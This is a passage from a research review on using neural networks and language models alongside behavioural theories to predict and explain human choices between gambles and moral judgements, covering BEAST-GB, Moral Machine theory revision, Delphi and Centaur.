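- Two utility functions. One treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other gives losses extra weight.
- Two probability weighting functions. One leaves probabilities as they are, and the other exaggerates low ones.
- A special rule for dominated gambles. The model ignores the values and predicts the same learned probability of choosing the dominated gamble every time.

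Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for mixing each pair of functions. For example, one utility function might count a loss at face value while the other counts it double. A gamble with equal chances of winning 10 and losing 8 is then worth +1 under the first function and −3 under the second. With three quarters of the weight on the first function, it is worth 0. Because the weights depend on both gambles, whether a gamble looks attractive can depend on the alternative.

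The researchers specified two functions of each kind, but the model learned their shapes from the data. One of the learned weighting functions exaggerates low probabilities, in a way that is closer to classic prospect theory than the single curve in the hierarchy was. This suggests the single curve was weak because it averaged over problems where people exaggerate low probabilities and problems where they don't. A parameter fitted to a whole dataset can be misleading in this way even when the theory fits fairly well.

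The mixture predicted the majority's choice correctly 84.15% of the time and needed less data than the context-dependent network. Removing parts of the model showed that the choice between utility functions was the most important context effect. The best predictors of that choice were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied. A version whose mixing networks received the payoffs but not the probabilities performed about as well.

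The model also predicted individuals reasonably well. Peterson and colleagues adjusted the version trained on everyone to each participant, then tested it on that person's other decisions. Its average squared error was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory, so most of the error remained. The main findings also held in a second dataset of 1,000 problems with new participants.

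The mixture of theories is an incomplete explanation. Its curves are easy to read, but neural networks still determine when each one is used, and the list of best predictors only summarises what those networks do. A theorist would want a rule for when people start to weigh losses more heavily, and an explanation of why they do.

It is also unclear how closely the mixture matches the context-dependent network. The mixture got 15.85% of majorities wrong and the network 15.19%, so if they erred on different problems, they would disagree on 31% of them. The true figure is probably much lower, since both are likely to make errors on close calls. There is some direct evidence of a match. When Peterson and colleagues mapped the network's internal activations, the problems for which the mixture used the loss-averse utility function formed distinct clusters, as did those for which it exaggerated low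 probabilities. The network therefore seems to distinguish between types of problems much as the mixture does, although this doesn't show that it treats each type the same way.

### Training a network on a theory first

Before large datasets existed, neural networks were poor at predicting people's choices between gambles. One benchmark was the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC15), in which researchers predicted choices on new problems. An ordinary network trained on the competition's payoffs and probabilities had a squared error of 0.0739, meaning its predictions were typically off by 27 percentage points. Predictions from a theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), were typically off by 10 points.

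BEAST simulates 4,000 choosers. Each one adds up the difference between the gambles' expected values, the difference between a few mentally sampled payoffs, and random noise. Bourgin and colleagues write that the samples are meant to capture people's tendencies to assume the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care more about whether a payoff is a gain or a loss than about its size, and try to avoid immediate regret.

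In the problem from the first section, 63% of choices went to a gamble with a 95% chance of 21 and a 5% chance of 23, over one with a 95% chance of 26 and a 5% chance of losing 1. The second gamble has the higher expected value and would pay more 95% of the time, so avoiding regret also favours it. But someone who assumes the worst would prefer the first (21 against −1), as would someone who treats the outcomes as equally likely (an average of 22 against 12.5). BEAST can therefore predict split choices without a curve for utility or probability.

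Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, see a deeper difference between BEAST and prospect theory. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated odds and value each gamble by itself, whereas BEAST assumes that they doubt the description, use it to recall similar situations and try to do what worked best in those.

Bourgin and colleagues first trained a network to reproduce BEAST's predictions on about 100,000 artificial problems, then continued training it on human choices. They made the later adjustments very small so that the network would keep what it had learned from BEAST.

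| Human choices used in training | Error without BEAST | Error with BEAST first |
|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | 0.0739 | 0.0053 |
| 1% of the choices13k training set | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| All of the choices13k training set | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

The pretrained network beat every earlier model on CPC15, but its advantage almost disappeared on the full choices13k data. The other network had learned about as much from roughly 10,400 problems as it could have from the theory. A mean squared error of 0.0095 corresponds to a typical miss of just under 10 percentage points, about the same as the standard error in the example with 15 people. If that example is typical, most of the remaining error is sampling noise, which leaves little room for any model to improve.

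### BEAST-GB

Another way to combine theory and machine learning is to give the algorithm the theory's predictions as an input. A model of this kind won the next competition, CPC18, in which entrants could learn from 210 problems and had to predict choices on 60 new ones. The winner, now called BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs are descriptions of the problem, measures of the separate tendencies in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction.

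Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, measure each entry's accuracy by the number of people one would have to observe on a problem before their average predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner, BEAST-GB, scored 23.7. The runner-up, a version of BEAST without machine learning, scored 22.7, which was not significantly lower. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and finished sixteenth out of 20. BEAST-GB did worse without either BEAST's prediction or the separate tendencies as inputs.

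Erev and colleagues argue that the two competitions challenge the assumptions behind prospect theory. BEAST predicted much better on 48 test problems without feedback or hidden probabilities, scoring 15.2 against 7.2 for the better of two versions of prospect theory. But BEAST combines many assumptions, so its accuracy doesn't show that one of them, that people doubt the stated odds, is correct. All seven entries that combined theory with machine learning used BEAST or a close variant, but this isn't strong evidence either, because the organisers had published BEAST as a baseline for entrants to build on.

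BEAST-GB's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST, so BEAST accounts for 93% of the variation in them. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that BEAST's mechanisms can therefore explain most of what BEAST-GB predicts, which is a claim about fidelity in this report's terms. But a high correlation is unsurprising, because BEAST's prediction is one of BEAST-GB's inputs. And the other 7% contains whatever made BEAST-GB more accurate than BEAST, which is what one would most like to explain.

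A theory can be a useful input even when its predictions are wrong. Plonsky and colleagues point out that an algorithm based on decision trees would do just as well with one minus BEAST's prediction, because it can learn to reverse it. One version of prospect theory had a squared error of 0.1406 by itself, but an algorithm that used it as an input had an error of 0.0232. The theory's predicted shares were far off, but they still distinguished between problems in a useful way. So if adding a theory improves a learning algorithm, this shows that the theory contains relevant information, but not that people choose in the way it describes.

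In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested BEAST-GB on two large datasets. It predicted choices better than both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. In new experimental settings, it also predicted better than direct generalisation from choices observed elsewhere. The machine learning models that Liang describes lost their advantage over economic theories in new settings, so anchoring the algorithm in a theory, as BEAST-GB does, may help with that weakness. BEAST alone is not the best model for large datasets, and on choices13k it predicted less well than Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network.

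BEAST-GB is still hard to interpret because it runs 38 inputs through many decision trees. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky instead rewrote BEAST so that a computer can tune its parameters the way it tunes a network's weights. This lets researchers fit the theory itself to large datasets while its parameters keep their psychological meaning.

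### Gambles described in words

All these models receive exact payoffs and probabilities, which people rarely have outside the laboratory. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) had a language model describe 1,000 pairs of gambles without giving any payoffs or probabilities. About 31 people answered each problem, and their bonus depended on what the chosen gambles paid.

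One example is the earlier choice between a certain 1 and a gamble that pays 5 or 2. When the options are described in words instead of numbers, the certain option "may seem appealing for its consistency", and the gamble suits people who enjoy the chance of a larger gain. A cautious reader could sensibly choose the certain option, because nothing in the text shows that the gamble always pays more.

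The researchers trained several models on 900 of the problems and tested them on the other 100. The best was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, which they fine-tuned to predict the share of people who chose each option.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and on numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and on choices simulated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
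| Small network given a numerical summary of the text | 0.0138 |
| Language models answering as if they were participants | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Algorithm given BEAST's tendencies, as judged by a language model | 0.0395 |

Adding theory never helped on the verbal descriptions. On numerical gambles from choices13k, by contrast, BEAST-GB had a slightly lower error than a fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.0094 versus 0.0104). That comparison used 104 problems, and both models predicted the majority choice correctly in 89% of them. The gap between the best and worst methods on the verbal descriptions is much larger.

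BEAST may still be right about verbal choices. To apply it, a language model had to judge from a vague description which option had, say, the better worst case. If those judgments were poor, even a correct theory would have failed. The results show that a theory needs usable inputs before it can help with text. The same problem arises with reward models, which read whole conversations. Marantz and Plonsky compared only predictions, so it is still unknown which features of the descriptions GPT-4o relied on.

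### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, show how a theory can predict choices well without describing how people make them. Their 2,640 participants decided which of two customers to target with a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Each option is a gamble that could produce zero, one or two sales. Half of the participants saw the probability of each outcome, and the other half saw only the customers' chances of buying.

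Prospect theory applied to the implied gambles predicted choices well. But to use those gambles, participants in the second group would have had to work out the probabilities. They probably didn't, because showing people the probabilities changed their choices substantially. Simpler formulas based on the customers' chances of buying, and on how much the promotion raised those chances, described the second group's choices without requiring that calculation. If someone trained a network on this group's choices and used prospect theory as a probe, the theory might fit well even though its explanation was false.

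The same can happen with a network. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) used simulated choosers who picked repeatedly among four options and learned from changing rewards. One network trained on the choices and rewards gave the next choice a typical probability of 68%. When trained without the rewards, it gave 62%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. It could predict much of the behaviour from past choices alone, even though the choosers were learning from rewards.

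A theory can predict a population's choices and still misdescribe the people in it. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) calls BEAST the leading predictive model for the kind of gambles used in the competitions, but finds that nearly half of the individuals it studied choose more regularly than BEAST implies. Some of the variation that BEAST attributes to random sampling may therefore come from different people following different, fairly stable rules.

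Erev and colleagues accept that prediction is not enough and propose a competition for explanations. Each entrant would describe a model on one page, and independent judges would use the description to guess the model's predictions on new problems. An entry would do best if the judges could anticipate its predictions and those predictions matched people's choices.

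## What have theories revealed about networks that predict moral judgements?

Agrawal and colleagues developed SRM on the Moral Machine dilemmas, which have no standard formula like expected value to start from. The dilemmas come from an online experiment that collected about forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. Each dilemma shows a driverless car that will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stays in its lane or swerves. The groups are made up of twenty types of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

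### The starting theories

All the theories give each group a value and use the softmax rule to predict which group people will save. The "utilitarian" theory adds up the worth of the characters:

v = Σ u_i l_i

Here u_i is the worth of character type i and l_i is the number of them in the group. The name is loose, because the theory can value a doctor above a homeless person, while utilitarian philosophers usually count everyone equally. The "deontological" theory ignores who the characters are and applies rules:

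v = Σ λ_m f_m

The term f_m is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ_m is the strength of the principle. There were two principles. A group loses value if the car has to swerve to save it, and it loses value if it is crossing illegally. The hybrid theory adds the two sums together:

v = Σ u_i l_i + Σ λ_m f_m

The model had 22 weights, one for each character type and one for each principle. The neural network had three layers of 32 units and took 42 inputs: 20 counts for each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal.

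The table below reports accuracy and AUC, the area under the curve. AUC is the chance that the model gave the left group a higher probability of being saved in a random decision where the participant saved the left group than in a random decision where the participant saved the right group. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUC can improve when accuracy doesn't, because changing a prediction from 60% to 80% doesn't change which choice the model predicts.

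| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts between groups | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3: contrasts combined with lane or signal | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4: contrasts combined with both | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

### A dilemma that the data got wrong

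In the dilemma with the largest raw residual, the car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive. A dog and three cats are in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the humans. The hybrid theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues found 45 similar dilemmas with at least fifty answers each. All had the same kinds of people in the car's path, an equal number of pets in the other lane and no crossing signal. In 44 of them, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans. The exception was the dilemma with the 649 answers, so the theory was probably right and the data for that dilemma wrong.

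Agrawal and colleagues describe this data point as noisy, but sampling noise cannot explain it. With 649 people and a true share of 17%, the standard error would be only 1.5 points. A recording error or one person answering repeatedly seems more likely. The network therefore helped with a problem that the mathematical argument for SRM doesn't cover. It had learned from thousands of similar dilemmas, so one corrupted entry hardly affected its prediction, but it would not have helped if the same fault had affected all of them.

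The raw residuals were still useful in the first round. Three of the five largest showed a real fault in the theory, and on those the network agreed with the participants to within 8 points. The residuals became less useful as the theory improved, because the real faults dropped from the top of the list while the corrupted entries stayed there. The dilemma with the 649 answers ranked first in every round.

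### Four rounds of corrections

The largest smoothed residuals were mostly choices between a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preliminary version of the study, gives an example in which a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. About 78% of participants saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the theory predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in worth between a woman and a cat.

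The researchers added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. A second group of errors led them to add another that favours the young over the old. With a man in the car's path and a boy in the other lane, 11% of participants saved the man. The theory predicted 42%, and the network predicted 10%.

They then added four more contrasts of this kind: more people against fewer, female against male, fit against fat, and high status against low. In the second round they added contrasts for pregnant women, doctors and criminals, and divided age more finely. In the last two rounds they let each contrast depend on the car's lane and the crossing signal.

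Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic method. It started with 1,562 terms, covering the hybrid theory's inputs and their two- and three-way combinations, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights could plausibly be zero. The remaining 181 terms gave an accuracy of 75.8% and an AUC of 0.819, worse than the theory achieved after round 1 with only six added principles. The method couldn't have found "humans against animals", because recognising such a dilemma requires checking all twenty character types at once.

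### Reading the final theory

The final theory has 211 weights. Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable, and anyone can work out its predictions by hand. Suppose a man is in the car's path, a dog is in the other lane and there is no signal. The difference in value between them is:

| Part of the theory | Man against dog | Criminal against dog |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in worth | +0.006 | −0.426 |
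| Penalty for swerving | −0.427 | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals | +1.034 | +1.034 |
| The same, when the car is heading for the humans | +0.828 | +0.828 |
| Criminals against animals | | −0.727 |
| The same, when the car is heading for the criminal | | −0.427 |
| Total | +1.441 | −0.145 |
| Predicted share saving the human | 81% | 46% |
| Actual share | 79% | 44% |

The theory predicts well, but its individual weights are easy to misread. A man's worth is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333, which on their own would suggest that people value them equally. The weight of 1.034 for humans against animals isn't a direct measure of people's preference for humans either. The theory also has separate weights for when the car is heading for the humans (0.828) and when it is heading for the animals (−0.207), and the general weight is the difference between them, apart from rounding. The same is true of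 all 21 contrasts in the theory. Because the three terms overlap completely, the data determine only their combined effects, and how these are divided among the weights depends on the fitting method. It is safer to interpret the theory's predictions for whole dilemmas than its individual weights.

### Testing three effects on new participants

Agrawal and colleagues tested three effects suggested by the later rounds. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 326 or 489 answers to each dilemma.

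The researchers call the first effect criminal dehumanisation. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than each of the other people in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant. Most participants still saved the criminal over the dog, with shares between 63% and 78%. The effect had the same direction in the Moral Machine data, which came from different participants, but the shares there were lower, between 37% and 56%.

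The evidence that people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans comes from the fitted theory, which needed a penalty for criminals when they were weighed against animals, in addition to their lower general worth. The experiment can't show this, because people who simply valued criminals less in every situation would also save them over dogs less often.

The second effect concerns children's responsibility for crossing illegally. Suppose people choose whether to save a child or an old person, and then an ordinary adult joins each side. Any theory that adds up the worth of each person predicts no change, because the two adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, adding the adults made little difference when the child's group was crossing legally or without a signal. When it was crossing illegally, the share of people who saved the child's group fell by 11 to 13 percentage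 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law, but not a group that includes an adult.

They predicted a significant difference in four comparisons and none in eight. Two of the twelve predictions failed:

- For girls crossing illegally in the car's path, the difference was 5 points and not significant.
- For boys crossing legally in the car's path, there was a significant difference of 6 points where the researchers had predicted none.

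The second failure is more serious. When boys in the car's path were crossing illegally, the difference was 7 points, so the law hardly mattered in that lane. The published table also lists the higher shares under the dilemmas with an added adult, whereas the text and the Moral Machine data show the reverse. The column labels are probably swapped, but if they are correct, the effect was in the wrong direction.

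The third effect concerns pedestrians crossing where there is no signal. When the car was heading for a man with a woman in the other lane, or for a large person with an athlete in the other lane, people saved the pedestrian in the car's path less often than the midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing, as if that pedestrian were crossing illegally. When the positions were reversed, the rate was roughly at the midpoint. All eight predictions held in the new experiment. For example, 14% saved an adult man in the car's path when there was no signal, while the midpoint was 25%.

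Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they want to save. But part of the gap would arise without any such bias, because the softmax curve is not a straight line. Suppose crossing legally raises the man's value by 1.1 and crossing illegally lowers it by 1.1, about the theory's general weight for the signal. If 14% save him when there is no signal, the halfway point between the legal and illegal rates would be 19%, which accounts for about 5 of the 11 points. The same calculation explains a smaller part of the gap in the Moral Machine data, where 19% saved the man and the halfway point was 39%. When the car is heading for the woman, her chance of being saved is near 50%, where the curve is symmetrical, so the halfway rule should hold anyway.

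### How much did the researchers supply?

Agrawal and colleagues point out that the six contrasts added in round 1 were the six types of dilemma that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately created, and that participants were never told about these types. Still, someone choosing between one boy and one old man would easily notice that the dilemma is about age. The network could find the categories because the designers had built many dilemmas around them, which doesn't show whether people use the same categories in less tidy situations.

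In the final study, these six contrasts account for a third of the improvement in accuracy over the hybrid theory and about half of the improvement in AUC. In the preliminary version, which used 12.5 million decisions, they closed most of the gap to the network, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, against the network's 77.4%. SRM therefore partly recovered the design of the experiment. The three effects tested on new participants are better evidence that it can find something new, since they involve combinations the designers hadn't set out to study.

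The researchers also had to decide which errors belonged together and what to call them. The residuals in round 1 pointed to two contrasts, and the researchers added six because they recognised the pattern. They didn't test whether another team would group the errors the same way. A different grouping might predict equally well and suggest a different explanation, such as plain dislike of criminals instead of dehumanisation.

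### A newer network for the same dilemmas

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on Moral Machine decisions. The network has about 104,000 parameters and predicts 77.1% of decisions correctly. They then did something close to fitting the utilitarian theory to it. They derived a moral weight for each character type from pairwise comparisons, added up the weights on each side and checked how often the network favoured the side with the higher total.

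The network and the additive score agreed on 92.1% of 350,000 test cases. Always picking the more common side would have matched the network on 77.7%, so the additive score removed about 65% of the disagreements left by that rule. This agreement is a measure of fidelity, and it suggests that most of the network's choices follow a simple sum. Applying SRM would mean examining the nearly 28,000 disagreements for missing principles, but Goel and colleagues didn't analyse them.

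They also looked for the part of the network that computes the additive score. Switching off the 45 units they identified reduced the agreement by only 1.2 percentage points. The score describes the network's behaviour fairly well, but those units account for little of that behaviour.

### Predicting judgements of everyday situations

Few people will ever have to choose whom a driverless car should kill. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* argues that moral psychology has relied too much on extreme hypothetical cases and neglected everyday conflicts. A network has to read text to predict judgements about these everyday conflicts.

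*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi usually classifies a single action as good, bad or a matter of discretion, so it predicts approval rather than a choice between two options. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched people's judgements on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for the language model GPT-4 without special training. This doesn't make it a better predictor than the Moral Machine networks, because many of Delphi's examples have an obvious answer, while the Moral Machine presents dilemmas that divide people.

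General-purpose language models can also answer moral dilemmas directly. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the larger ones mostly match the aggregate preferences in the Moral Machine data, but give nearly certain answers where people are divided. A softmax theory fitted to such a model could get the relative weights right but overstate how consistently people choose.

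### Has anyone fitted a moral theory to these networks?

For networks that read text, the closest attempt is *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022), which adapted three psychological questionnaires for Delphi. On one that measures five moral concerns, Delphi put care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On another that measures two parts of utilitarianism, it always agreed that everyone's welfare counts equally and never agreed that harming some people is acceptable for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that these answers resemble the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the training data.

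They then used these results to predict Delphi's answers to other problems, which is a better test of an explanation than the questionnaires. Delphi had rejected harm for the greater good, so they expected it to reject sacrificing one person to save several. It did in nine of ten cases, but it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one. Delphi had also put care and fairness first, so they expected it to accept actions that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. It rated all five such actions as wrong, as well as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

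The questionnaire scores also hid contradictions. Two statements were supposed to measure the same respect for religion, but Delphi scored 3.5 out of 10 on the one about religious tradition and 10 out of 10 on the one about scripture, so an average would describe neither answer. Fraser and colleagues didn't estimate a theory's weights from Delphi's outputs or measure fidelity over a large set of situations, and no one else seems to have done so either.

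The recent study *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* labels the answers of two language models according to moral theories. Both models often avoided direct personal harm, and in everyday cases they chose the deontological option. Such labels show which answers fit a theory, but not how a model would trade one principle against another.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for the moral concerns in the activations of language models. The theory behind the five-concern questionnaire separates care and fairness from the concerns that bind groups, such as loyalty. The study found no evidence of that division, but its test was too weak to rule it out.

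In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) fitted an interpretable model directly to people's judgements. They asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or stay neutral about actions such as lying and stealing in 300 short scenarios. Their method groups scenarios that people judged similarly, has a language model list the features of each group, and learns a weight for every feature. It predicted the most common judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly, which is roughly the rate for guessing among three answers.

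Readable features can still be wrong. In an example from Morlat and colleagues, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The model put this scenario in the right group, but the features listed as the reason include an armed attacker, and the text doesn't mention a weapon or an attack by the stranger. When the input is text, someone has to check the features as well as the weights.

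### Does predicting moral judgement make it right?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that an average of people's moral opinions is no substitute for ethics. Moral views change because people argue and dissent, but a network trained on today's opinions can only reproduce them. Talat and colleagues add that the answer "it's wrong" is an instruction about how to act, even if the system's developers only meant to describe what others think.

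Jiang and colleagues reply that their aim is descriptive. They released the judgements without endorsing them, acknowledge that Delphi has social and cultural biases, and say that it isn't ready to guide people's decisions. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that ethics should use general principles to correct common judgements, as well as the other way round. When they combined Delphi with ten moral rules, its accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult, morally charged questions but fell by 2 points on ordinary examples.

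The reply works well for research like the Moral Machine study, because a theory can correctly describe what people think even when they are wrong, and can make their mistakes easier to see. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues describe how a learning algorithm could reveal which factors influence doctors when they ration scarce treatment, including factors missing from the official guidelines. People would then have to decide whether those factors were sound considerations or biases. Similarly, the Moral Machine theory shows that participants favoured athletes over large people, and Fraser and colleagues argue that no one should program that preference into a car.

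The reply is less convincing when developers use the predictions to control another system. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a program that writes stories. Delphi's predictions of what people would approve of then set the standard for what the program should write.

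## Can the search for a better theory be automated?

SRM is slow because researchers need thousands of choices on a single task to train the network, and then someone has to find the pattern in the residuals by what Binz and colleagues call the "method of staring". Their automated version replaces that network with Centaur, which had already learned from many experiments, and uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, instead of a person to find the pattern.

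### One network for many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments they transcribed into plain text. It covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and then everything one participant saw and chose, in order. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training objective counted only errors on participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices and not to write instructions.

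The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to what people actually did. (It is a geometric mean, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options where similar tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
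| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none tested |

Centaur beat the existing theories in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them, but the comparison put the theories at a disadvantage. Each theory had one set of parameters for everybody, although psychologists usually fit a theory to each person separately. Centaur can pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices in the text. On the new tasks, the theories also had to use parameters from the most similar old task. The 38% is barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

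### Does Centaur behave like a person?

A model can predict people's next choices but fail to reproduce their behavior when it makes the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a task with two options, where the better option becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always expects people to repeat their last choice will be right most of the time. But if it makes the choices itself, it will never switch options, even after the other one becomes better.

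Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on three tasks, feeding its own choices back to it. In the switching task, Centaur never changed option in some runs, and Llama without the extra training adapted better. In a card-sorting task outside Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people do. In the third task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explores about as much as people in the same task. Binz and colleagues estimated a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often the chosen option was the better one, which may explain part of the disagreement.

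*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. The point about mechanism stands, but the trained model is more specific to humans than the method is. In one of Binz and colleagues' tests, it predicted human moves in economic games 64% of the time but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time.

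Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (April 2026) develop the same objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-like output that a system works as a human does. Their analysis covers a two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. They scored Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour, 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning require, and 0.37 for generality, which gave a weighted total of 0.42. The total depends on their scoring choices, since mechanism counts for half of it, and half of the generality score is for senses and movement, which no text model has. When they varied the weights, the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

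They also tried to show that ordinary language models can match Centaur. They gave five of them a document about the task's rewards, and these models gave people's choices a typical probability of 56% to 58%, compared with Centaur's 60%. But when Da Pelo and colleagues removed the information about the current trial's rewards, which people don't have when they choose, the two models they retested fell to about 50% and 51%, roughly chance. The experiment therefore does little to show that Centaur's accuracy is easy to reproduce.

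The objection about mechanism matters less for SRM than it might seem, because the explanation comes from the theory, not the network. It would matter much more if Centaur predicted choices by a shortcut, because the theory would then be revised to imitate it. Two groups of critics found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the record of past choices.

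### Smaller models and the shortcut question

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) tested the shortcut idea on a wider range of tasks. Its fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, were trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. Across 27 experiments, eight of the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing without the instructions. When placeholders such as "a shape" replaced what participants had seen and been told, the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still when given only the past choices.

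These models therefore do use the content of the experiments. But missing information alone should make a model's predictions less certain, not worse than chance. The unfamiliar prompts probably also disrupted the models' predictions, so the result overstates how much their accuracy depends on the content. The result also comes from smaller models, not Centaur itself.

Model size hardly mattered for experiments in the training data. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants' choices as well as Centaur did. On 18 new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices. The study concludes that such models can estimate a noise ceiling for the kinds of experiments they were trained on, but that nobody has validated them for other kinds.

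Centaur saves researchers from collecting thousands of choices mainly where Psych-101 already contains similar experiments. This limits the promise of using SRM without a new dataset.

### A theory revised by hand

Binz and colleagues first used Centaur for SRM on an experiment in which people judged which of two fictional products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts' reliabilities were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Fewer than a hundred people took part, far too few to train a separate network. The original study had compared three theories:

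- Take-the-best: follow the most reliable expert who approves of only one product.
- Equal weighting: count the approvals.
- Weighted additive: add up the approvals, each weighted by the expert's reliability.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They wrote this as a formula and looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat it by the most. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but with the backing of a more reliable expert. People were evidently not saving the reliable expert for ties, so the researchers mixed the two rules:

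v = σ × (approvals weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

The weights in the first part reproduce take-the-best because each is larger than the sum of the later ones. Suppose the best expert approves only product A, and the two least reliable experts approve only product B. A is worth 1 for any σ, and B is worth 2 − 1.625σ. Someone with a σ of 0.7 values B at 0.86 and prefers A, while someone with a σ of 0.3 values B at 1.51 and prefers B.

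They compared the theories by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × log(probability of all the choices)

Lower scores are better, and the first term penalises a theory for flexibility. DeepSeek-R1's theory scored 181.7, the mixture 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. Each participant made 96 choices, so if these scores are averages per person, random guessing would score 133. A theory with an adjustable noise level should never do much worse than that, because the noise can be set high enough to make its predictions random. Something probably went wrong in fitting DeepSeek-R1's theory, and if so, the drop to 71.7 overstates what the revision achieved.

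### Automated scientific minimization of regret

Binz and colleagues then automated the revision with a method they call automated scientific minimization of regret (ASMR). They used the same experiment and again included only participants who were not in Centaur's training data.

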